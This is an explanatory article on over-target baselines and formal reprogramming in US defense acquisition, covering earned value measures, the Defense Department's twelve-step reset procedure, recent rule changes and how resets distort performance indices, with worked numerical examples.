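# Over-target baselines and formal reprogramming in defense acquisition

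## What a baseline is and who may change it

The US Defense Department, now also called the Department of War, buys aircraft, ships, missiles and satellites through acquisition programs that can last for decades. Early in each program, officials approve a baseline, which is a plan for what the department will get, what it will cost and when it will arrive. Managers, auditors and Congress judge progress against that plan. Many programs overrun, and when an overrun makes the baseline impossible to meet, the department has formal ways to replace it with an achievable one. These resets are lawful and often sensible, but they also make a troubled program look healthier immediately, because they narrow the gap between the plan and the program's actual results without changing those results.

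A large contract has its own baseline, which the contractor draws up and uses to manage the work. The program as a whole, which may span many contracts along with the government's own testing and office costs, has a separate acquisition program baseline. Different people have the authority to change each one, and resetting a contract's baseline does not by itself reset the program's.

### The contract: budget, progress and cost

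Contractors on major defense work use earned value management, a method that tracks a contract by comparing the budget, the work done and the money spent. The Department of Defense's *EVM Definitions* sets out the official terms. The contract budget base is the negotiated cost of the contract plus the estimated cost of any work the government has ordered but the two sides have not yet priced. It excludes the contractor's profit. Most of this sum becomes the performance measurement baseline, in which every piece of work has a budget and dates. The contractor's managers hold back the rest as management reserve for risks and unforeseen work within the contract's scope.

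A hypothetical contract for ten radar sets has a budget base of $100 million. The contractor keeps $10 million in reserve and budgets the other $90 million over ten months, for one set a month at $9 million each. After five months, it has finished four sets and spent $48 million.

| Measure | Meaning | Radar contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planned value | Budget for the work scheduled to date | 5 sets × $9m = $45m |
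| Earned value | Budget for the work done to date | 4 sets × $9m = $36m |
| Actual cost | What the finished work cost | $48m |
| Schedule variance | Earned value − planned value | −$9m |
| Cost variance | Earned value − actual cost | −$12m |
| Cost performance index (CPI) | Earned value ÷ actual cost | 0.75 |
| Estimate at completion | Actual cost + estimated cost of the remaining work | $48m + $72m = $120m |

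A CPI of 0.75 means that each dollar spent has bought 75 cents' worth of budgeted work. The estimate at completion involves more judgment than the other figures. The $72 million assumes that the six remaining sets will cost $12 million apiece, as the first four did. Extrapolating this way is a reasonable first guess, but the department expects a contractor to consider labor rates, material prices, risks and the schedule before naming a figure.

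### Why an unattainable baseline stops being useful

The radar contractor has $42 million of its $90 million left for six sets, or $7 million each, and it has been paying $12 million. The department's definitions include a ratio for this comparison, the to-complete performance index, which is the budget for the remaining work divided by the money left to do it. Here the index is $54 million over $42 million, or about 1.29. The contractor has worked at an efficiency of 0.75 so far and would have to do the remaining work at 1.29 to finish on budget. Releasing the whole reserve would raise the allowance to about $8.7 million a set, still well below the $12 million each has cost.

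Managers also use the baseline to spot new problems, which is harder if the old plan stays in place after a large overrun. Suppose the contractor finishes one set in month six for $12 million, the usual cost by now, and another in month seven for $14 million because a supplier has failed. Under the old plan, the cumulative cost variance goes from −$12 million to −$15 million and then to −$20 million. Each report shows a large and growing overrun, as earlier reports did, so the supplier's failure is easy to miss. Against a budget of $12 million a set, month six would have added no variance, and month seven would have added only the $2 million overrun caused by the supplier's failure.

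An analyst could still recover the information by calculating the CPI for each month separately, which would show it falling from 0.75 to 0.64. But earned value reporting relies on thresholds, and the contractor must investigate, explain and correct any variance beyond a set size. If nearly every account is over its threshold every month, the thresholds no longer distinguish one account from another, and the explanations turn into boilerplate. Similarly, a team can't use a schedule full of deadlines that have already passed to decide the order of next month's work.

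The Department of Defense's *Over Target Baseline and Over Target Schedule Guide* (2012) makes this case for resetting a contract. According to the guide, a reset will provide an achievable plan, indicators that are meaningful again and renewed commitment from the people doing the work, but it will not by itself prevent further cost growth or improve planning. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, accepts the same reasoning for whole programs. Its *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), an otherwise critical audit, states that a new baseline serves "an important management control purpose" once a program's goals are out of reach.

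### Replanning, formal reprogramming and rebaselining

Replanning means rearranging the remaining work within the contract's existing budget and dates. The radar contractor would be replanning if it released some reserve, or moved budget from a task that is going well to one that is not, as long as the total stayed within $100 million and the last set was still due on the contract date. The guide lets the contractor do this under its own documented procedures.

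Replanning within the contract budget is not enough for the radar contract, because the six remaining sets need $72 million and their budget plus the entire reserve comes to $64 million. Setting a realistic budget for them would require formal reprogramming, which means replanning the remaining work so that its budget or its dates exceed what the contract provides. When the budget exceeds that amount, the result is an over-target baseline. Here the budgets would total at least $108 million ($36 million for the finished sets and $72 million for the others), while the contract budget base would stay at $100 million. The $12 million already overspent on the first four sets would remain visible as a variance unless the parties also chose to set that variance to zero.

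An over-target schedule runs past the contract's completion date. It usually comes with extra budget, because work that takes longer tends to cost more. The guide calls it critical that both sides understand that the contractor still owes delivery by the original contract dates and still faces any penalty or lost incentive the contract attaches to missing them.

Formal reprogramming changes the budget used to measure a contractor's work, not the funding the government commits and pays. Once an over-target baseline is in place, the budget no longer corresponds to the funding. Who pays for the extra costs depends on the type of contract. Under a fixed-price incentive contract, the government's liability stops at a ceiling price, and the contractor pays any costs above it regardless of the new baseline. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government generally owes the costs, so if the new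 estimate exceeds the available funds, the government's program manager has to find more money or cut the work. Budget officials also use the word "reprogramming" to mean shifting congressional appropriations from one account or purpose to another, which changes what the government can spend but not the contractor's baseline.

"Rebaselining" is a looser term. The guide uses it for any major realignment of a contract's baseline, whether or not the new baseline stays within the contract's limits. GAO uses it for replacing an entire program's approved baseline, and most of the argument about hidden cost growth is about this kind of rebaselining.

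### The program's baseline

An acquisition program baseline is much less detailed than a contractor's month-by-month budget. GAO described it in 2005 as setting goals for performance, schedule, quantity and cost. Each goal has an objective, which is what the military user wants and expects, and a threshold, which is the worst value that would still give the user the needed capability. The schedule goals cover at least the program's start, its main decision points and the date the system is first usable in operations. The cost goals include development, procurement, construction and unit cost. The department calculates unit cost in two ways: procurement cost divided by the number procured, and all acquisition spending divided by the number of complete units. Unit cost matters to Congress because it shows how much the money buys. If the department halves an order and saves only a quarter of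 the cost, total spending falls but each unit costs 50 percent more.

A program enters technology development at Milestone A, full development at Milestone B and production at Milestone C, and each milestone has its own baseline. The Milestone B baseline is normally the first full estimate, and GAO noted that people sometimes call it the program's original business case. A program can have several approved baselines over the years, but only one is in force at a time. It gets a new one when its requirements change, it moves to the next phase, it is restructured, or a cost overrun or delay exceeds set limits. Only some of these events are signs of trouble. A program that rebaselines on entering production may be doing what it planned, so the number of rebaselinings is weak evidence of failure on its own.

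### Who asks, who approves and who is told

Resetting a baseline can weaken accountability. GAO writes that a program's rebaseline "resets the measurement of cost growth to zero", so a reader who sees only the latest comparison cannot tell whether the program met its original baseline or was just given a new one. The department has the same concern about contracts. Its guide says that formal reprogramming should ideally happen no more than once in a contract's life, and it lists annual resets among the signs of "attempts to hide true performance from decision makers". Someone else has to agree to a new plan because the people who first learn that the old one is hopeless are usually those whose record a new one would improve.

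| Event | Who asks | Who approves | Who is told |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over-target baseline or schedule on a contract | The contractor | The government customer, for which the contracting officer acts on the contract | The program office, through the contractor's regular performance reports |
| New baseline for a program | The program manager | The milestone decision authority | Congress, in a later Selected Acquisition Report |
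| Unit cost breach on a program | Nobody; cost growth past a legal threshold triggers it | The Secretary of Defense, who must certify a program with a critical breach or see it end | Congress |

The Selected Acquisition Report is the department's periodic report to Congress on a major program's cost, schedule and performance. When GAO wrote in 2005, neither law nor policy required the department to tell Congress about a rebaselining when it happened, so the department could wait until the next annual report. Congress kept control over unit cost breaches, called Nunn-McCurdy breaches after the two legislators behind the rule, and the department cannot waive the duty to report them.

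### Milestone authority after the reforms of 2025 and 2026

The official who serves as milestone decision authority varies from program to program. Under the Department of Defense's *Section 825 Memo and Guidance* (2017), the choice for the largest programs depended on their category. In categories IB and IC, the authority was the service acquisition executive, the senior acquisition official of a military department. IB held programs that reached Milestone A after October 1, 2016, and IC held older ones that the Pentagon had delegated. In category ID, the under secretary for acquisition kept the role or gave it to another official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, on grounds listed in law. The secretary of the military department could ask for it back.

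In November 2025 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an overhaul centered on replacing program executive officers with portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of related programs. Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025), a law firm's analysis of the order, describes these executives as making cost, schedule and performance decisions that prioritize speed, and as solely accountable for the outcome. They still report through the service acquisition executive. Congress then put the position into law in section 1802 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which has program managers report directly to the portfolio executive, according to Holland & Knight's summary (2025).

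Running a program and approving its milestones are separate powers, however, and the order did not settle who approves milestones for every service at once. The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* promises the new executives "expanded authorities" over resources, requirements and acquisition decisions, but does not mention milestones in that passage. Hegseth also gave the department 150 days to rewrite its acquisition instructions, which would have put the deadline in early April 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, shows a change to the general instruction on April 8. As of June, it showed no change since 2021 to the instruction that governs major programs.

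The Air Force went further on July 4, 2026, when it turned all its program executive officers into portfolio acquisition executives. According to AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026), the memorandum that made this change also delegated milestone decision authority to them. The exceptions are category ID programs, programs that the service acquisition executive has designated as special interest, and programs under a separate portfolio manager for critical major weapon systems. Because categories IB and IC are not excepted, the delegation appears to cover major programs whose milestones the service acquisition executive used to decide. It applies only to the Air Force; an Army or Navy portfolio acquisition executive has the same authority only where that service has delegated it.

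If the authority to approve baselines is delegated along with milestone authority, as GAO's description of the role implies, the official responsible for an Air Force portfolio's results can also approve the new baselines that define success for many of its programs. That should make resets faster, but it also removes some of the separation between the person who requests a new baseline and the person who approves it. That separation was much of the reason for requiring approval. Covington notes that the 2025 order did not change the statutes, so the order alone could not remove the duty to report a unit cost breach to Congress.

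## Resetting one contract: the Defense Department's procedure

A contract clause requires defense contractors to ask permission before a reset, and the December 2012 guide describes what both sides should do before and after the request. The department rewrote many of its procurement rules in 2025 and 2026, but the guide still applies. The clause still requires contractors to ask first, though it has a new number and now goes into fewer contracts.

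### The guide and the clause after the rule changes

As of May 2026, DoD's *Policy and Guidance* page on earned value management still listed the 2012 guide and no replacement. Government analysts were also still teaching from it. *Over Target Baseline/Schedule* (Bembers, 2025), a briefing from a government cost assessment group, reuses the guide's process chart. But the guide is advice, and only the clause binds the contractor.

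The clause belongs to the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds the department's own rules to the procurement regulation that federal agencies share. The published DFARS still contained the old version, *252.234-7002 Earned Value Management System* (2025), in August 2026, but DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 34* has required contracting officers to use clause 252.234-7999 instead since February 1. A class deviation lets an agency depart from the regulation for a whole category of contracts, and this one lasts until the department rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. The department has begun that work and is asking contractors for suggestions, according to Jackson Lewis' *DoD Seeks Contractors’ Input on Major Defense FAR Supplement Overhaul*. Contracts signed before February presumably keep the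 old clause unless the parties amend them.

Paragraph (h) of the new clause requires the contractor, "when indicated by contract performance", to request approval to start an over-target baseline or schedule. The request goes to the contracting officer, who has the legal authority to commit the government. It must include a rough projection of the cost or schedule growth, a position on whether to keep the existing variances, and a timetable for the reset. The guide lists the same three items.

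The bigger change is in which contracts carry the clause. *Revitalizing Earned Value Management Systems (EVMS)*, an article by the consulting firm Humphreys & Associates, explains that the threshold for cost and incentive contracts rose from $20 million to $50 million. At $100 million, the contractor also needs an earned value system that the government has found compliant. DoD exempts contracts that are primarily for software and discourages earned value management on firm-fixed-price work. A large software contract signed under the new rules may therefore have no earned value baseline to reset.

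The industry standard behind the clause, EIA-748, also changed in February 2026. The previous edition had 32 guidelines and required contractors only to notify the customer before using an over-target baseline; the department itself required approval. The new edition has 27 guidelines, the last of which is on over-target baselines and schedules, according to Humphreys & Associates' *Planning Ahead for the EIA-748 Standard for EVMS Revision E* (2025, updated October 2026). The firm expects the change to have little effect on contractors. The February clause still cites guidelines by their old numbers, up to 32, and will need to be reconciled with the new edition.

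### When a contract qualifies

The Department of Defense's guide lists 22 signs that a contract may need a reset. Some concern money, such as tasks with no budget or repeated use of management reserve to pay for newly discovered work. Others concern time, such as a schedule in which the remaining tasks need more days than the deadline allows. The rest suggest that the contractor's reports are unreliable. The most obvious of these is an estimate at completion lower than what the contractor has already spent. Another is a front-loaded baseline, which gives early tasks generous budgets and leaves later ones short, so the contract looks healthy until it is well along.

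The guide then offers numerical tests. The main one compares the estimated cost of the remaining work with the budget for it:

Growth in remaining cost = (estimate at completion − actual cost) ÷ (total budget − earned value) − 1

The guide illustrates resets with a contract that has a budget of 180 and an estimate at completion of 250 (all amounts are in millions of dollars). Suppose that the contractor is at month 25 of a planned 50. It has spent 100, has an earned value of 70 against a planned value of 85, and expects the remaining work to cost 150, including an allowance for risk. Suppose also that it has used up its reserve, so the contract budget base is 180 too. The budget for the remaining work is 180 − 70 = 110, so the remaining cost has grown by 150 ÷ 110 − 1, or 36 percent, which exceeds the guide's threshold of 15 percent.

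This test does not count the 30 that the contractor has already overspent. The total overrun is 70, of which 40 is still to come. Bembers likewise recommends a reset when the overrun is significant and "largely in the future". A new baseline does little for a contractor that overspent early but has enough budget for the rest of the work. It may be badly needed if the remaining budget is far too small, even when variances so far are small.

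The test also depends on a credible estimate, which the guide offers a way to check by comparing the contractor's efficiency so far with the efficiency the estimate requires. The contractor's CPI so far is 0.70, and doing the remaining 110 of budgeted work for 150 would require 0.73. A wide gap would suggest that the contractor was counting on a sudden improvement. Here the gap is small, but the estimate is still slightly optimistic because the remaining work would cost 157 at a CPI of 0.70.

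Not all practitioners use the guide's cut-offs. The table compares them with the different set in Humphreys & Associates' *Formal Reprogramming*. The example assumes a forecast duration of 58 months.

| Test | 2012 guide | Humphreys & Associates | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in remaining cost | Above 15% | At least 15% | 36% |
| Growth in total schedule | Above 10% | No figure | 16% |
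| Time left | At least 18 months | More than 6 months | 33 months |
| Share of work complete | More than 20% | 35% to 85% | 39% |
| Management reserve left | No figure | At or near zero | Zero |

The example meets both sets of criteria, but a contract near its start or end may not. A contract that is 25 percent complete is far enough along under the guide's criteria but too early under the consultants'. One with ten months left is too late for the guide, though the consultants would still consider it. The guide sets its cut-off at 18 months remaining because a reset can take up to six months and the new baseline should then be in use for at least a year. That makes its cut-off easier to defend than the consultants' six months, since a slow reset begun with six months left would end at about the same time as the work.

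Neither document gives data to support its numbers. The Department of Energy (DOE), which trains staff on the 2012 guide, attributes the guide's figures to benchmarking and experience. The guide calls them rules of thumb, to be used together and alongside a comparison of costs and benefits. The contract clause contains no numerical test, so a contractor that fails every rule of thumb may still ask for a reset, and a contracting officer may approve it.

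### The twelve steps

The guide divides a reset into twelve steps, some of which overlap. The customer (the government program office and its contracting officer) has to agree at several points.

| Steps | What the contractor does | What the customer must agree to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | Documents the need, plans the reset and requests approval | Starting the reset |
| 3–5 | Defines the remaining work and builds a new schedule | The scope, the acceptable risk of delay and the schedule |
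| 6–8 | Estimates the remaining cost and enters it in its earned value system | The scope, schedule and resources in the estimate |
| 9–12 | Checks and completes the new baseline | The estimate at completion, the final baseline and senior managers' commitment to it |

**Requesting the reset (steps 1 and 2).** The contractor decides whether to ask for a reset, because the reset is mainly meant to help it manage its own work. It writes a plan that covers the assumptions, the dates and the treatment of variances. The program office writes its expectations, and the two sides settle their differences. If the contractor expects to miss contract dates, the program office should coordinate the new dates with the military users who are waiting for the system.

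The contractor then sends the request to the contracting officer. The government normally acknowledges the request within 30 days, but neither the guide nor the clause sets a deadline for approving or rejecting it. Approval from the program manager alone isn't enough. Humphreys & Associates reports a rise in corrective action requests (formal notices of noncompliance) over resets, often because contractors had the program manager's approval but not the contracting officer's. The firm advises contractors to get written authorization from both before changing anything.

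At this stage the contracting officer has seen only a rough projection, so they can approve starting a reset but cannot yet give informed approval of the new baseline. That approval has to come in the later agreements.

Steps 3 to 5 cover scope and schedule. The government and the contractor first agree on what work remains, down to individual work packages, which are the tasks within each account. They may clarify the work but not add to it. If they find that the contract omits work the system needs, that work requires its own authorization, and the contractor tracks it separately so that its cost can be distinguished from the overrun.

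The contractor then builds a new schedule and runs a schedule risk assessment, which estimates the probability of finishing by a given date. The customer decides what probability is acceptable, normally 50 to 80 percent. This is one of the more demanding parts of the procedure, because the customer has to state how much risk of delay it will accept instead of just naming a date. At 50 percent, it accepts a schedule that is as likely to slip as to hold. Suppose the program office wants the system in 30 months and the assessment estimates a 20 percent chance of meeting that date. The contractor has to look for a better way to arrange the work. If it can't find one, the guide recommends a later date or a smaller scope.

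The customer and the contractor should agree on both scope and schedule before anyone starts the detailed cost estimate.

In steps 6 to 8, the contractor estimates the cost of the remaining work. It tells its control account managers, each responsible for a portion of the work, what remains to be done, when, and which variances it plans to adjust. The managers estimate the labor, materials, travel and other costs of each task, using government-accepted rates where they apply. This bottom-up estimate replaces the rough projection in the request.

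The contractor's program office then removes duplicated effort and may challenge the managers to lower their figures. Some of those reductions will be real savings, but others may repeat the optimism that ruined the first baseline, so the customer has good reason to be closely involved. The guide suggests that government technical staff either prepare the estimate alongside the contractor or formally review it.

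The two sides also need to agree on a new management reserve, which the contractor estimates from the remaining risks and how quickly it used the old reserve. Every task must have a realistic budget, since leaving some at zero would lead to another reset. Entering the estimate in the contractor's system can take from a few days to several months. Contractors often need two accounting periods, one to enter the data and another to correct errors.

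Steps 9 to 12 cover review and sign-off. The account managers check that the new baseline matches their plans, and the government decides whether to accept the estimate at completion. The contractor sets the budget for the remaining work equal to the estimate and makes its last corrections. The two sides then hold an integrated baseline review to examine whether the scope, schedule, budget and risks fit together. The guide requires this review for contracts that use the department's 2012 standard performance report and recommends it for others. Finally, senior managers on both sides review the result and commit to finishing the work within it.

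Bembers describes the customer's role as a series of separate meetings on scope, schedule and the estimate, followed by a review of whether the contractor built the baseline they had agreed on. The review matters because the numbers can change between the agreed estimate and the loaded baseline. The guide's sample approval letter also comes at this stage, after the joint review. In it, the contracting officer concurs with the reset as the contractor carried it out.

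During this process, the contractor may ask to report less. The guide allows the two sides to cut reporting to totals for the whole program and requires only that they continue to report actual cost, though it also warns that six months is too long to go without basic cost reporting. GAO's *Key Steps of the Overtarget Budget-Overtarget Schedule Process* recommends reporting against the old baseline until the new one is ready. This is safer, because actual cost alone would show the customer how much was being spent but not how much work had been done, and continued reporting leaves a record of where the contract stood just before the change.

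### Which variances to erase

In a reset, the parties may erase the accumulated overruns (the cost variance), the accumulated delays (the schedule variance), both or neither. The guide calls setting accumulated variances to zero a single point adjustment.

The new total budget equals the earned value after the adjustment plus the estimated cost of the remaining work. For the example contract, the choices come out as follows:

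| Variances erased | Planned value | Earned value | Actual cost | Schedule variance | Cost variance | Total budget |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the reset | 85 | 70 | 100 | −15 | −30 | 180 |
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 250 |
| Schedule only | 70 | 70 | 100 | 0 | −30 | 220 |
| Cost only | 115 | 100 | 100 | −15 | 0 | 250 |
| None | 85 | 70 | 100 | −15 | −30 | 220 |

To erase all the variances, the contractor raises both planned value and earned value to 100, the amount it has spent. The extra 30 of earned value is budget added to work it had already finished. With 150 budgeted for the remaining work, the total budget is 250, the same as the estimate at completion.

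To erase only the schedule variance, it lowers planned value to 70 and moves the overdue work and its budget into future months. Earned value stays at 70, so the total budget is 70 + 150 = 220. The estimate at completion is still 250. The difference of 30 is the past overspending, which remains as a cost variance.

The guide is inconsistent about the new total when only the cost variance is erased. One sentence puts it below the estimate at completion by the amount of the schedule variance, which would make it 235 here, but the guide's formula and diagram give 250. The higher figure makes more sense, because 235 would leave only 135 for work that the contractor expects to cost 150. Under this option and the last one, the guide also gives overdue work its new, higher budget, so planned value would be somewhat above the simplified figures in the table.

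The parties can also reset just one part of a contract, such as the work of a single troubled subcontractor, and leave the other variances alone. Whichever option they choose, they must not change actual cost, which has to match the contractor's accounting records.

GAO says erasing all variances is the most common choice and is justifiable because old variances can obscure progress against the new plan. DOE ranks this option last because it misstates the work done and distorts later performance figures. It considers erasing only the schedule variance a better approach. The Defense Department's guide says to choose by comparing costs and benefits, and that the government may refuse an adjustment if past performance is a good indicator of the future.

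By that standard, the example contract should keep its cost variance. The contractor has worked at an efficiency of 0.70 and expects 0.73 for the remaining work, so its past performance looks like a very good indicator of future performance. Moving the overdue tasks to achievable dates would still make the schedule usable again. A contractor that had replaced a failed supplier and redesigned the part would have a better argument for erasing the cost variance as well.

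This choice also affects the official overrun. The guide defines that figure as the new total budget minus the contract budget base, whichever option the parties pick, and recommends it for incentive calculations where they apply. If the parties erase all variances, the result is 250 − 180 = 70, which is the full overrun. If they keep the cost variance, the result is 220 − 180 = 40, even though the contract will still cost 70 more than its budget base. The guide acknowledges that the reported figures won't reconcile in this case but keeps the definition. The full overrun can be calculated under either option by subtracting the contract budget base from the estimate at completion.

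### What the contract still requires

A reset doesn't change the contract's scope, price, delivery dates or fee terms. In the example, delivery is still due in month 50, though the working schedule now runs to month 58. The government doesn't need to modify the contract to allow the reset. It may negotiate something in return for the delay, but that would be a separate contract change.

To protect these terms, the sample approval letter in the guide places the over-target amount outside the negotiated contract and excludes it from any fee, including award fees, which the government pays for good performance. A contractor that reads the letter as changing its terms must tell the contracting officer and wait until they resolve the matter. The guide also warns against resetting a contract just to earn a better award fee evaluation.

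The type of contract still determines who bears the overrun. Suppose the example is a fixed-price incentive contract with a ceiling price of 215. The government and the contractor share overruns by a formula up to the ceiling, but if the work costs 250, the contractor loses at least 35, regardless of the new baseline.

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government would generally owe the full 250 plus the fee. For these contracts, the sample letter adds a sentence in which the government recognizes its potential liability. The parties may set the new budget before the money is available, and doing so does not in itself violate the Antideficiency Act, the law against spending more than Congress has provided. The program manager must still prevent a violation. The contractor cannot carry out the larger plan beyond the program's approved funding unless it invests its own money and discloses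 the amount.

The government normally adds the funding through a separate overrun proposal. Bembers recommends negotiating it after the reset so that the proposal can use the new estimate, but notes that a contract about to run out of money may need it sooner. The briefing's sample contract has a target cost of $201 million and possible fees of $12 million. A $40 million overrun raises the total from $213 million to $253 million, but the fees stay at $12 million. DOE also adds funding for the overrun without increasing the fee, but it requires a contract modification to do so before the reset.

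### If the government says no

The government may refuse a reset because it doubts the estimate, can't afford the new total or thinks the contractor could still recover. The work must continue, so under the guide the two sides agree on a next step. The government can propose a smaller scope and ask how that would change the cost and schedule. Or it can state the latest date or highest cost it will accept and ask the contractor what would have to change to meet it.

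The guide's other suggestion is "factoring", which keeps the existing budget and spreads it over the remaining work. The guide gives an example in which the remaining budget covers only 75 percent of what the work needs, but it does not explain the calculation. Presumably, each task would get the same fraction of its estimated cost. In the example contract, the remaining budget of 110 covers 73 percent of the estimated 150, so a task that the contractor expects to cost 10 would get a budget of 7.3. If the task did cost 10, its CPI would be 0.73. Managers would treat 0.73 as normal and investigate anything lower.

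Factoring makes new problems visible without adding budget or erasing history. But nearly every task would still show an overrun, so the contractor would have to adjust its reporting thresholds or go back to explaining the same shortage every month.

A refusal doesn't save the government any money. As Bembers points out, the estimate at completion still includes the whole overrun, and the contractor still needs an overrun proposal to fund it.

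### Why one reset should be enough

The guide advises resetting a contract no more than once, partly because of the work involved. A reset involves nearly everyone who manages the contract, and DOE considers it at least as much work as building the original baseline. A properly done reset also should not need repeating, because both sides have agreed on the remaining scope, tested the schedule for risk, estimated each task and set aside a new reserve. If the new baseline also becomes unachievable, it is most likely because the estimate was unrealistic or nobody fixed the original problem.

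For that reason, the guide recommends that the parties identify what made the old plan fail and include the remedies in the plan for the reset. It also recommends watching the new reserve closely, because rapid use by the contractor in the first months is an early sign that the estimates were unrealistic.

One reset is the guide's ideal, but the guide allows exceptions and the contract clause sets no limit. A very long contract has more time for conditions to change, and a contractor that has performed well may discover late that its remaining budget is far too small. The contracting officer has to decide whether a second request reflects new circumstances or a failure to deal with the old ones.

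The guide criticizes annual resets much more harshly. It describes them as a way to hide true performance and attributes them to poor management discipline and an unwillingness to make realistic estimates. They also defeat the purpose of resetting. If each reset takes six months, a contractor that starts one every year has only six months to work to each new baseline, which is half the minimum in the guide for a reset to be worthwhile.

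## How a reset changes the performance figures

Once the parties to a contract erase its past variances, the cumulative CPI no longer measures how efficiently the contractor works. The example contract had spent $100 million and earned $70 million when the parties set planned and earned value to $100 million. Its CPI rose from 0.70 to 1.00, although nobody had finished any more work. If the contractor earns $40 million and spends $50 million over the next nine months, the cumulative CPI will be 0.93, but the CPI for those nine months will be 0.80.

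| | Before the reset | Just after | Nine months later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earned value | 70 | 100 | 140 |
| Actual cost | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Budget for remaining work | 110 | 150 | 110 |
| Cumulative CPI | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| CPI since the reset | n/a | n/a | 0.80 |
| Forecast from cumulative CPI | 257.1 | 250 | 267.9 |
| Forecast from CPI since the reset | n/a | n/a | 287.5 |

The contractor has earned 80 cents of budgeted work per dollar since the reset. The cumulative CPI is higher, at 140 ÷ 150, or 0.93, because it also counts the first 100 of earned value and the first 100 of cost. The parties set those two amounts equal, so they don't measure performance, but they pull the average toward 1.00.

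The forecasts differ for the same reason. With 110 of budgeted work left, an efficiency of 0.80 implies another 137.5 of spending and a final cost of 287.5, which is 37.5 over the new budget of 250. The cumulative index implies a final cost of 267.9, which misses more than half of that overrun.

Waiting doesn't fully correct the cumulative CPI after a reset. If the contractor works at 0.80 until the end, it will spend 287.5 to earn 250, and its final cumulative CPI will be 0.87. According to the Department of Defense's 2012 guide, if a reset comes two years into a contract, the equalized figures can outweigh new performance data for years.

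### Measuring from the reset date

The guide's remedy is to subtract the values at the reset from the current ones:

- Cost variance since reset = (earned value now − earned value at reset) − (actual cost now − actual cost at reset)
- Schedule variance since reset = (earned value now − earned value at reset) − (planned value now − planned value at reset)
- CPI since reset = (earned value now − earned value at reset) ÷ (actual cost now − actual cost at reset)
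- Schedule performance index since reset = (earned value now − earned value at reset) ÷ (planned value now − planned value at reset)

The values "at reset" are those in place once the reset is complete, including any adjustment. In the example, earned value at reset is 100. An analyst who mistakenly used the old value of 70 would get a CPI of 70 ÷ 50, or 1.40.

A similar error can occur in forecasting. A common shortcut divides the total budget by the CPI, and for such forecasts the guide advises using the CPI measured since the reset. Taken literally, that gives 250 ÷ 0.80 = 312.5, which is too high because it applies the 0.80 to work the contractor has already paid for. It is safer to divide only the remaining budget by the new CPI and then add the actual cost, which gives 287.5.

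Even the correct CPI since the reset isn't comparable with the old one. The reset raised the budget for the remaining work from 110 to 150. If it raised every task's budget in proportion, the 40 the contractor earned would have been worth only about 29 under the old plan, for a CPI of 0.59. A manager who saw the CPI rise from 0.70 to 0.80 might conclude that the contractor had improved, when it had become less efficient.

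Keeping the cost variance avoids the artificial jump to 1.00, but the cumulative figures still combine work measured against two budgets. The contract would show 110 earned for 150 spent, a cumulative CPI of 0.73, and a forecast of 300. That forecast is higher than 287.5 because the early work is measured against the old, tighter budget. If no adjustment is made, the guide still describes cumulative trends as useful but recommends comparing them with the trends since the reset.

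Some measures remain valid after a full adjustment. The ordinary cost variance (140 − 150 = −10) equals the variance since the reset, because both start from zero. The to-complete index is also valid, since it depends only on the remaining budget and the money left. To finish within the estimate of 250, the contractor would have to do 110 of work for 100, an efficiency of 1.10. The relevant comparison is with the efficiency of 0.80 since the reset rather than the cumulative 0.93.

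The guide also says that percent complete and percent spent are valid, though both should drop as the budget grows. In the example, percent spent falls from 56 to 40, but percent complete rises from 39 to 40 because erasing the cost variance adds 30 to the earned value of finished work. Percent complete is therefore a poor measure of progress over a period that includes a full adjustment.

Planned value and earned value are budget figures, which people can revise by agreement, but actual cost is money the contractor has spent. The rule against changing actual cost in a reset leaves outsiders a fixed figure from which to reconstruct the overrun.

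### Where the overrun stays on record

The contractor's standard performance report records the history in two places. Format 1, which lists costs by type of work, ends with a reconciliation to the contract budget base. One line shows the variance that the reset removed (−30 for the example contract), and the next shows the sum of that variance and the variance since the reset (−40). Format 3, which tracks the baseline, shows the contract budget base, the new total budget and the difference between them.

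The guide cites the Format 1 reconciliation lines to answer the charge that a reset erases past performance. It also acknowledges that a reset masks performance against the negotiated contract value, and its warning about annual resets assumes that people can use them to hide results. These positions are compatible, but the reconciliation preserves little of the performance history. It records the size of the old variance but not the monthly trend that led to it, which a reader would have to recover from earlier reports.

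The reconciliation can also go wrong because, as Bembers points out, the newer electronic reporting format, the IPMDAR, reverses the sign of the adjustment. A contractor that erased an unfavorable variance reports an offsetting favorable one, and the format has no field for the total. Software that still adds the adjustment to the current variance would compute −10 + 30 and show the example contract 20 ahead on cost, when it is 40 behind. An analyst who knows about the change can correct the sign, but probably not someone reading a finished dashboard.

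How readers interpret the figures therefore depends largely on how the program office draws its charts. The guide recommends marking the reset on any chart that covers the whole contract and starting new trend lines at the old variance, so that managers can still see the earlier overrun. Such a chart would be hard to misread. A plain line of cumulative CPI would jump from 0.70 to 1.00 and then decline slightly, which looks like a recovery followed by a small setback. A line that began at the reset would show only the decline. For people who read only a summary, it would be better to show the total contract variance, which would go from −30 to −40 without a break, beside the CPI since the reset.

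A reset hides poor efficiency much more than it hides the total cost, at least when the parties also set a realistic estimate. *Successful Implementation of an Over Target Baseline/Schedule from a Government Perspective* (Annunziato, Donaldson and colleagues, 2012) gives an example. Before the reset, the contract has a CPI of 0.601 and an estimate at completion of 1,012,565, which it could meet only at an efficiency of 2.04. After the reset, the CPI is 1.000 and the estimate nearly doubles to 1,985,675.

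Annunziato and colleagues, who worked for a consulting firm and an Air Force space center, set a goal of keeping both performance indices above 1.0 after a reset. A contractor could meet that goal by working well or by negotiating a generous new budget, so the indices alone can't show which it did.

### What happened to forecasts on real contracts

In *Single Point Adjustments* (2001), David Bachman, an analyst for the Pentagon's missile defense organization, compared forecasts before and after adjustments on real contracts. He chose four of the organization's 13 projects that were reporting earned value data and forecast the final cost of each with three common indices: CPI, a weighted mix of CPI and the schedule index, and the product of CPI and the schedule index.

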